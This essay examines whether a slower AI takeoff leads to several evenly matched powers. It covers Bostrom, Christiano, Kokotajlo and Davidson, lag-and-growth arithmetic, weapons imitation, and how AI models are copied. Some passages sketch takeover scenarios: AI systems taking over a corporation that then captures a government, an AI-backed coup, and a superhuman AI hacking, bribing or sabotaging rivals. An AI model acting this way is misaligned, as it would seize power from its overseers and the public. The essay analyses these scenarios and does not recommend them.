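# Does a slower spread of powerful AI lead to a multipolar world?

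## The claim and its terms

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. They disagree about how long that period will last and who will hold power when it ends, and they often treat the two questions as one. If AI improves suddenly, the reasoning goes, the first project to reach those abilities will be too far ahead to catch before any other has properly started, and the world becomes unipolar, with one actor holding most of the power. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to catch up, and the world stays multipolar, with three or more actors of comparable strength. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says a slow takeoff "might tend toward multipolarity" because more actors get time to close an early lead.

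Kokotajlo (2019) gives the fullest version of the claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which sets out an argument he kept hearing in conversation and then disputes it. The argument is roughly that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. So AI should develop the way industry did in the Industrial Revolution, continuously and in many places at once. Other projects buy or steal whatever one project finds. If a front-runner does appear, the others can combine against it, as weaker states have often armed or allied against the strongest (political scientists call this balancing).

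The part about trade is stronger than it looks, because a project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them, while its rivals spend that kind of income on more computers and research. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom defenders of the claim often cite, argued in reply to Kokotajlo that the hoarder should therefore end up with less technology than its ordinary competitors. A leader would then have to choose between selling, which spreads the gains, and hoarding, which leaves less money for its own research. If it hoards, it also has to stop spies and leaks, and then face a coalition.

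### Where the claim comes from

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, linked the speed of takeoff to the number of winners in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one began. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, with none ever having an overwhelming lead. He left both outcomes open for speeds in between. The winner of a fast takeoff might hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom treated whether the winner would use that advantage as a separate question.

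Bostrom called this a first cut, but then qualified much of it. Followers can catch up by copying the leader, but this advantage need not grow as the gap widens. A follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, or may lack machinery that can run the leader's latest methods. A leader with a large enough lead could also stop its leaks or sabotage its rivals. Bostrom also expected growth to speed up once AI systems did most of the work of improving themselves, and he thought this raised the chance of a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast" (*Superintelligence*).

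His historical evidence comes from six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The second to succeed was between one and sixty months behind the first. Gaps of that size are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so if takeoff is slow, the runner-up begins its own before the leader has finished. The two could still be far apart in strength at any given moment, depending on how much progress the leader makes during the gap.

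Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, drew the line differently, between a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") and a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm ("slow takeoff"). So even by his definition, a slow takeoff could happen within a single firm. He expected a slow takeoff, adopting a position the economist Robin Hanson had defended earlier, but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

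Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson, who modelled this kind of takeoff, thinks "slow" is the wrong word for it. In Davidson's forecast, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress of that sort is continuous but very steep.

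Bostrom would not have called a transition of about four years slow either. His scale and Christiano's measure somewhat different things, but four years falls between Bostrom's "weeks" and his "many years or decades", in the range where he thought one winner or several could emerge. An argument that combines Christiano's "slow" with Bostrom's conclusion about many winners therefore uses the word in two different senses.

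*Takeoff speeds* is mostly about economic growth and contains less about power than its reputation suggests. Christiano did write that in the fast scenario whoever builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work) has a decisive strategic advantage. The claim that nobody gets one in the slow scenario needs a separate argument. The closest he comes to one is his remark that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. But this compares an earlier system with a later one, and the same company could own both. It implies a rival nearly as strong as the leader only if the rival has the slightly worse system.

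Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about an even earlier step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of what is in a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He also asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, so usefulness should rise more smoothly with AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a small technical lead could matter enormously even if the technology itself improves without a jump.

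Christiano made his most direct statement about power earlier, in an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He agreed that very fast change would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Another participant cited an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

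Those numbers are reassuring about small projects, but they have little bearing on a government that starts with a tenth or a quarter of the world economy. Christiano was much less confident about governments. In the 2019 exchange with Kokotajlo, he agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time if progress accelerated. Even if AI is an unexceptional technology, that is a weak guarantee of a multipolar world, since ordinary technologies have created empires and monopolies before.

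### Three kinds of slowness

"Slow" can mean at least three things, and any of them can happen without the others. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, may improve slowly. The technology may spread slowly from the leader to its rivals. Or the countries and organisations that already have access may be slow to use it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known recent defenders of the view that AI will be taken up slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, deciding to use those products, and the wider social process through which use grows. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity, because safety requirements, habits and the need to reorganise work slow it down.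 Many people can have access to AI but use it little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They add that their argument would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not forecast that power will stay dispersed. They leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They list concentration of power among the risks that AI carries if it is a normal technology, and they recommend competition and open models as part of the remedy. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this has a major effect on their power. The journalist Derek Thompson reads them as treating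 winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies as normal consequences of new technology, which seems fair.

In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months, because the core techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They add that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They therefore expect rivals to copy capabilities quickly even though organisations adopt them slowly, and if either of these keeps rivals close to the leader, it is the quick copying.

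Two of these speeds can have different effects, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the leader's capability doubles at a steady rate and its rival follows the same path some years behind.

| Doubling time of the frontier | Rival's lag | Rival's capability as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 71% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

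Slower improvement at the frontier helps the rival, but slower spread hurts it. If both slow by the same factor, as in the last row, the rival's position doesn't change. The calculation treats capability as a single number and assumes the lag can vary independently of the pace of progress. The second simplification is more doubtful, because AI that speeds up invention might also speed up copying.

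Slow uptake works differently. It protects a follower only when the leader is the slower of the two. Suppose the leader has eight units of capability and the follower has four. If the leader's armed forces and firms use a quarter of what they have, and the follower's use half, the two act with equal strength. If the fractions are swapped, the leader is four times as strong in practice, though its technology is only twice as good.

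### Whose power counts

Polarity is a count of roughly equal powers, so the answer depends on what one counts. CeSIA ask whether power becomes concentrated in a single AI system or organisation or remains distributed among several, while students of international politics usually count states. Three equally capable companies in one country are three powers if one counts companies, but only one if one counts states and the government can direct all three. Two states with one national project each make a bipolar world with no competition inside either state. Bostrom looked within organisations and measured the size of a winning project by how many people's desires would control its design. A very large organisation may be very small in that sense.

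A company may also be far ahead of every other company and still not be an independent power, because a government can take it over. Bostrom thought a front-runner would be especially vulnerable to expropriation, taxation and antitrust action. Christiano said something similar in the discussion that Grace hosted. He thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

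A multipolar world also requires more than the absence of a decisive strategic advantage, so the usual argument is incomplete. A country can be unable to dominate the world and still be much stronger than any other, or two countries can be much stronger than the rest. A leading country can also hold what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage well before it could win a war against everyone. Economic feedback widens such a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

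One of CeSIA's examples of multipolarity is a world in which many actors reach similar capabilities through open-source models or AI services. Including services looks like a mistake, because a firm or foreign ministry that rents AI over the internet has the capability on its supplier's terms and loses it if the supplier, or the supplier's government, ends the contract. Many actors can use AI this way while control remains very concentrated, just as millions of households can depend on one electricity company. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is a better example because nobody can recall it. Even then, the user needs enough hardware to run it at scale, and its developer may be keeping a stronger model in-house.

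### From gradual progress to a multipolar world

With the terms apart, the claim turns out to be a chain. For gradual progress to leave power divided among several actors, something like the following has to be true:

1. A lead in time stays a modest gap in capability while the follower catches up.
2. Rivals can copy what the leader has, including the know-how that nobody writes down.
3. Armed forces and other organisations that obtain the technology reorganise themselves enough to use it.
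4. Follower economies put it to wide use about as fast as the leader's economy does.
5. The leader cannot reinvest its early gains so effectively that the gap keeps growing.
6. Whatever inequality is left does not turn into domination, because others can deter the leader, resist it or combine against it.

The conclusion can still hold if one link in the argument fails. For instance, if weaker states reliably combine against the strongest, the world may stay multipolar despite large inequalities in technology. Some failures also work against the leader. An army that invents a weapon but cannot reorganise around it leaves the idea for others to use.

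## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

Suppose a follower goes down the same path as the leader, L years later. The follower now stands where the leader stood L years ago, so the gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since. If the leader's capability A grows at a continuous rate g, then A(t) = A(0)·e^(gt). The follower has A(t − L), and dividing one by the other gives

capability ratio = e^(gL)

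If capability grows exponentially, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the lag, not on the starting level or the date. A lag of one doubling time means the leader is twice as capable, whether doubling takes a month or a generation.

This lets one compare cases that look nothing alike:

| Growth of the frontier | Follower's lag | Growth × lag | Capability ratio |
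|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 42 years | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 140% a year | 6 months | 0.70 | 2.0 |

The top row resembles ordinary economic growth, with a lag of 42 years, about the average delay with which countries have taken up new technologies. The bottom row is closer to what people imagine for AI. Its frontier moves seventy times as fast, yet the follower is slightly better off, because the lag is 84 times shorter. (A continuous rate of 140 per cent is faster than it sounds, since it compounds to a fourfold gain each year. If capability rose by 140 per cent from one year to the next, the ratio in the bottom row would be about 1.5.)

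So slower growth can leave a larger gap than faster growth if the lag is also longer. People who argue that gradual progress leads to evenly matched rivals are assuming, usually without saying so, that the lag stays roughly the same.

The ratio also has to be measured on a scale where "twice as much" is meaningful, such as economic output or the number of human researchers an AI system could replace. Most test scores are not on such a scale.

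*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) gives an early version of the formula. It compares the technology in use with the best that existing knowledge would allow, but the same mathematics applies to two rivals. In the paper's simplest model, the technology in use lags behind the best possible by a fixed number of years, and the lag is shorter where managers are better educated. The paper's evidence is that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier.

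They were not satisfied with this model, because people should adopt faster when there is more to gain. In their other model, practice therefore catches up with the frontier at a speed proportional to the gap between them. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at 1 + g/c, where g is the frontier's growth rate and c is the rate at which the follower closes the gap. If c is 50 per cent a year, the leader ends up 1.04 times as capable as the follower when the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year, and 3.8 times as capable when it grows at 140 per cent. The time lag, however, falls from about two years to just under one.

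Faster growth shortens the leader's lead in time but increases the ratio of its capability to the follower's. The follower copies more each year because there is more to copy, but not enough to keep that ratio from rising. A shrinking time lead therefore doesn't show that rivals are becoming more equal in capability.

### When growth accelerates

If g changes over time, the same formula holds with g replaced by the leader's average growth rate over the last L years. A follower who stays six months behind therefore falls further behind in capability whenever growth speeds up.

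A simple model of acceleration is dA/dt = A², in units that make the constant equal to one. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate equals A itself, so a system that is twice as capable also improves twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution is A = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula diverges, meaning that it gives an infinite value. The follower has 1/(T − t + L), and the ratio is

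(T − t + L)/(T − t)

With a lag of six months it develops like this:

| Time left before T | Leader's growth rate | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% a year | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 200% a year | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 2,000% a year | 11 |

Two years before T, the race looks close, with the follower at 80 per cent of the leader's level. The same half-year lag later produces an elevenfold gap. If growth does accelerate like this, years of close competition are weak evidence that rivals will stay close.

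Real growth cannot follow this model all the way to T, however. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen before T. Experiments take time to run, factories take time to build, and energy and matter are limited.

The world's population followed almost exactly this curve and then left it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people who can communicate form ever larger coalitions against nature, so that a bigger population grows faster. In the best fit, dN/dt was very nearly proportional to N², where N is the population, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years. The fitted curve went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they picked Friday 13 November as the date.

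About 8.3 billion people were alive that day. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), the equation tracked population totals well until the late 1970s, but the link between a larger population and faster growth had begun to weaken in the mid-1960s. Demographers had pointed to a hard limit straight away. A population can't double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop, according to a report from the journal Science excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But growth slowed long before it came near that limit, because people began having fewer children.

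Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. The paper supports this, since von Foerster and colleagues end it by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on fertility that would hold the population constant. For AI, too, the growth process could change well before it reaches a physical limit.

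A limit on how fast capability can grow also limits the gap, because a follower six months behind can trail by no more doublings than fit in six months. If each doubling takes at least one month, the leader can be at most 64 times as capable. If it takes at least six months, the ceiling is 2, and if it takes at least a year, about 1.4. If the frontier eventually stops moving, a follower that can keep going catches up L years later. The largest gap depends on how fast growth is at its peak and whether that peak lasts about as long as the lag, not on the date T.

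### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 argument can be read as a claim about growth multiplied by lag. He granted Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate the world.

He began by considering how large an advantage a thirty-year lead gave in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer ones. He borrowed chess's rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. If thirty years was enough for that advantage then, three years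 should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. Leads of that size are common in technology.

The historical step is less certain than the arithmetic. One commenter objected that a Germany sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its tanks. Kokotajlo answered that it would have conquered western Europe first and then used the industry there. Neither claimed to be a historian, and the exchange mainly shows how much a military lead depends on the economy that supports it.

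Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without discovering more ideas than everyone else combined. In the model, several projects discover ideas, and each decides whether to publish an idea or hoard it. A project can use every public idea plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also speeds up discovery, that project's lead keeps growing.

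This works only if the hoard stays secret and somebody pays for it. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up tenfold. Funding did not require profit, since DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made one at that time and was losing something like a billion dollars a year. He doubted that a coalition could easily form against the leader, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and he added that a successful coalition would be one more project with a decisive advantage.

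He later partly accepted Christiano's point that a hoarder forgoes income. In an economy growing that fast, investors who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor a few years later. A government doesn't have this problem, because it can tax the whole booming economy and spend the revenue on a secret project.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew his central argument. The more serious flaw was that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time, and as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

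He explained it with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays fixed. If only 10 per cent of the leading project's new ideas are its own and the other 90 per cent are public, it is as though a strong wind were supplying most of the acceleration and pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

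Suppose, for example, that the leader has 1,100 ideas and its rival has 1,000, and each gains about 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Then progress speeds up tenfold. Over the next year both gain 900 public ideas, and the leader adds 100 of its own while the rival adds 90. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 110, but the rival now gains 990 ideas a year, so it is only about forty days behind. If capability is measured by counting ideas, the ratio between the two has fallen from 1.10 to 1.06.

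Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up, but he gave up the assumption that a project could easily carry today's lead in years into the faster period. When most progress is shared, acceleration shortens both the lead needed and the leader's actual lead, so the two effects roughly cancel. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least to the extent that progress is spread across many projects. I wouldn't quite call this a victory for the multipolar view, though, because a leader that does most of its own research keeps its lead in time, and acceleration then widens the gap in capability, as the formula predicts.

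One commenter partly revived the original argument by pointing out that leaks, theft and spying are largely social processes and may not speed up as much as the technology does. Hoarding would then be easier than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but he didn't know whether it outweighed the automatic shortening of lead times.

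He also kept two exceptions. One is a takeoff that lasts several years but is very uneven, with perhaps 30 per cent of strategically relevant research progress happening inside a single corporation. He thought a share that large at the start would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

He offered no calculation for the 30 per cent, and a simple one suggests that the share would have to grow. Suppose a firm makes 30 per cent of all new discoveries and hoards them, while everyone else publishes. In the long run the firm can use everything and the others can use 70 per cent, a ratio of 1.43, or a lead of about half a doubling time. The ratio would be only 1.11 for a firm with 10 per cent, and 10 for one with 90 per cent. So 30 per cent matters mostly as a starting point, if better technology lets the firm take a rising share of later discoveries. It could also matter more if the last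 few ideas are worth far more than the rest, as Yudkowsky argued about chimpanzees and humans.

The other exception is major states, for which Christiano had already conceded the point. Kokotajlo added that the line between states and companies is less firm than it looks, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, rather than through war, quite possibly after its own AI systems had taken over the corporation.

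### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through growth alone, leaving war aside. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

He starts from the claim that AI and robots able to do all human work would let a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then accelerate, though he notes that most economists don't expect this. He models each economy with the same accelerating curve as above and varies only its starting size. Without trade or copying, a larger economy is a fixed amount of time ahead on that curve, so its lead in output grows faster and faster.

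In Davidson's example, an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 per cent. If both economies eventually double their output every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128, and the leader produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent, or China to about two-thirds. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's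 share rose only from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, far short of half. Davidson's alternative is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which he says already produces over half of world output. His figures for the main members add up to only about 50.5 per cent, so losing almost any of them would take the bloc below half.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require work in many countries and chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, as is a trade deal in which the leader uses its strong position to keep its share.

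The objection he finds convincing is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover things, while followers can take apart a robot, train their own models on the outputs of a rented one, or learn from an announcement that something works. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

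A leading country could try to stop this, but its own companies would undermine the effort. When an American firm sells advanced technology to a German one, both gain, but the rest of the world also learns something about how to make it. That knowledge reduces America's future share of output at no cost to the seller, so the government would have to block sales that make the country richer in the short run. Davidson also expects much of the new manufacturing to take place abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too.

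The claim now requires the country or bloc to have more than half of world output, accept a temporary loss, act as a coordinated whole and try hard to prevent copying. Davidson sees two main ways this could happen. In the more likely one, the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, or China leads a bloc that does the reverse. In the other, a small group stages a coup and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

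Members of any winning bloc also have reason to distrust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the other 25. The 51 might foresee this and choose not to exclude anyone in the first place. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. A commenter doubted the second reply, asking what power the government would have over a rich minority that no longer needed the rest of the population.

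Even complete success might not last, because followers catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson argues that a country could make its lead permanent by expanding into space and claiming the rest while it was far ahead. Whether its share of that energy could exceed its share of world output would depend on how much an early start helps.

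Davidson thinks a single company is much less likely to outgrow the world. It would have to hold a monopoly on the best AI long enough to build up more physical capital than everyone else has, which is about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead, its factories and robots would have to double every month. He estimates that they would double closer to once a year just after AI reaches human level. He later decided that the nine months should start after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, which raises the company's chances.

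Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the comments about copying. He argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if one country's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals will copy things that are already obsolete. Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than invention, when the copier has clues to start from. They turned out to be picturing different worlds. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader has superhuman AI and everyone else is working with people or much weaker systems. Davidson assumed that other countries rent the leader's AI or use a rival's that is a few months behind.

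Davidson estimated that in a very fast burst of software progress, a six-month lead could put the leader ahead by about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He agreed that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI. A millionfold gain in six months means doubling about every nine days. If physical capital doubles once a year, the same lead leaves the leader with only 40 per cent more of it. The outcome would therefore depend on how quickly the leader could turn its software into factories.

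Most of their remaining disagreement is about this. Davidson expects the software burst to end, after which followers get equally good AI and may still have years of industrial growth in which to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that the leader has more than half of the useful economy before anyone else catches up. He thought that even a country as small as Israel might achieve this with a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. He withdrew one version of the example because the United States had so much more computing power.

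They also disagreed about how much the leader would need other people's cooperation. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company, and that foreign governments could tax factories on their soil. Kokotajlo replied that a superhuman AI could buy out ASML's suppliers, hack the company or bribe its staff, and that European colonisers had also built their factories on other people's land. Davidson still thought that replacing ASML would take many months, but he accepted that if the leader could use sabotage to hold back every rival for years, ASML would have no other AI company to wait for.

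## How hard it is to copy the leader's weapons and AI models

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed mostly about how quickly a follower can copy the leader, and both had to guess. Economic historians and political scientists have debated the same question for much longer, usually about factories and weapons.

The idea that backwardness brings an advantage goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who asked in a 1951 essay how Germany had overtaken Britain as Europe's leading industrial economy. He concluded that a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and introduce the same innovations faster, more cheaply and more systematically. China-US Focus, a magazine about relations between the two countries, argues that China can likewise imitate American weapons instead of inventing its own, so better technology may not keep the United States ahead for long.

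### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares how rivals fared in matching two advanced weapons introduced a century apart. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, made earlier battleships obsolete with its all-big-gun armament and turbine engines. Germany faced serious obstacles but commissioned its first comparable ship, the Nassau, in 1909. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, entered service in 2005. China had advantages including global trade in components, modern communications and a massive espionage campaign, but it still had no fighter as good when the article came out.

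Andrea and Mauro Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter combines many advanced technologies, and much of the difficulty lies in making them all work together, which is called systems integration. Engineers learn this through years of designing, testing and repairing things. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down, and some is spread across the organisation, so each person knows only a piece of it. A spy who steals the drawing of an engine blade still lacks the experience engineers gained from the blades that failed. *Why China has not Caught up yet* argues that complexity has also changed how states produce weapons, enough to cancel out the help that copiers get from globalisation.

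Stealth aircraft are a good test of how hard it is to copy the leader's weapons, because much of the science is public. A Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and American professors have published technical insights since the 1980s. Russia and China also examined the wreck of an F-117, a US stealth aircraft lost over Serbia. Yet according to *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* in The Diplomat, some thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, no country besides the United States had fielded anything like the F-22 or the B-2 bomber.

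The others lacked near-perfect workmanship. A couple of loose fasteners can make a stealth jet visible to radar, and small dimples in a submarine's hull can expose it to sonar. Changing one part also disrupts other parts. When American engineers added radar-absorbing material to the U-2 spy plane, they spoiled its aerodynamics, and the pilot died on the first test flight.

The article started a long argument. In *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), published in the same journal, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article and the Gillis answered them. In The Diplomat, Robert Farley objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied that being second may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to beat the other side's radar and a slightly worse one may fail.

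They also conceded that a country can make up for worse technology with electronic warfare, planning and tactics, as Serbia did in 1999. This matters for the balance of power because a rival can then stay dangerous without copying the weapon.

#### How the forecast has aged

Chinese weapons have improved a great deal since 2019. China now builds its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers, with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters, armed with Chinese PL-15 missiles, shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, according to American officials. In September 2025 the Chinese navy showed its J-35 stealth fighter taking off from the aircraft carrier Fujian with an electromagnetic catapult, a system only the United States had put on a carrier before.

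One of the Gillis' own examples was China's older carrier fighter, the J-15, whose engines were so weak that it could take off from the short ramp of a Chinese carrier with only half its fuel or half its missiles. A catapult removes much of that handicap without a better engine. In missiles, too, China has done well where it set its own course. In 2019 it paraded a hypersonic glide missile, the DF-17, before the United States had fielded one.

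This doesn't refute the article, which stressed qualities that governments keep secret, such as how visible an aircraft is to radar and how reliable its engines are. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, a much longer gap than the three years for the German battleship, and even then the Gillis did not count the J-20 as a match. But anyone who took the article to mean that China would remain far behind in the air should be less confident now.

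It's also hard to tell from two cases how much of a delay came from the weapon and how much from the country copying it. Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal and made more steel, while China in the 1990s was poor and bought its best fighters and engines from Russia. If part of China's delay came from that starting point, the delay should shrink as Chinese industry matures, even as weapons become more complex.

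The fighter case is a problem for the claim that slow progress produces evenly matched rivals. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011 and had no successor in service by 2025, so China was trying to match a capability that barely changed, and it still needed well over a decade.

### Copying a model and copying its maker

An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet. Its trained parameters are numbers in a file, and a copy of the file works exactly as well as the original. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

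But the file is only the finished model. Running it for millions of users takes many chips, and building a better one takes researchers, data and many experiments. The Gillis' argument applies here too, because a large training run also depends on many parts working together and on know-how that nobody has written down. A follower with only the leader's file is a little like an air force with a fleet of F-22s and no factory, and it matches the leader only until the leader builds its next model.

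The main ways of copying differ in how much of this they hand over:

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | The idea, and evidence that it works | Unpublished details, and the compute to use it |
| Staff who change employers | Unwritten know-how | The old employer's code, data and chips |
| Open-weight models | A working model to run and modify | The full recipe, and any better model held back |
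| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | The parameters, and how its maker produced them |
| Theft | The parameters or code | Whatever the leader discovers next |

Tacit knowledge spreads best when staff change employers. AI researchers do this often, whereas in the stealth case American aerospace engineers did not routinely take jobs in Chengdu. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, so China can also develop much of the know-how at home.

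Open-weight release gives followers more than any other channel does. Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find, but people who already have a copy keep it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers of open models cannot make users install later corrections either. Chinese companies have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models, so models now spread this way from China to the rest of the world as well as into China.

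Publishing models also helps Chinese companies catch up with each other. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. An American lead over last year's best Chinese developer is less reassuring if another Chinese company can start from that developer's published model.

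Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it some of the trial and error the leader went through. This works best for skills that show in the answers. The follower also needs access to the leader's model, and the leader can close accounts it suspects. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

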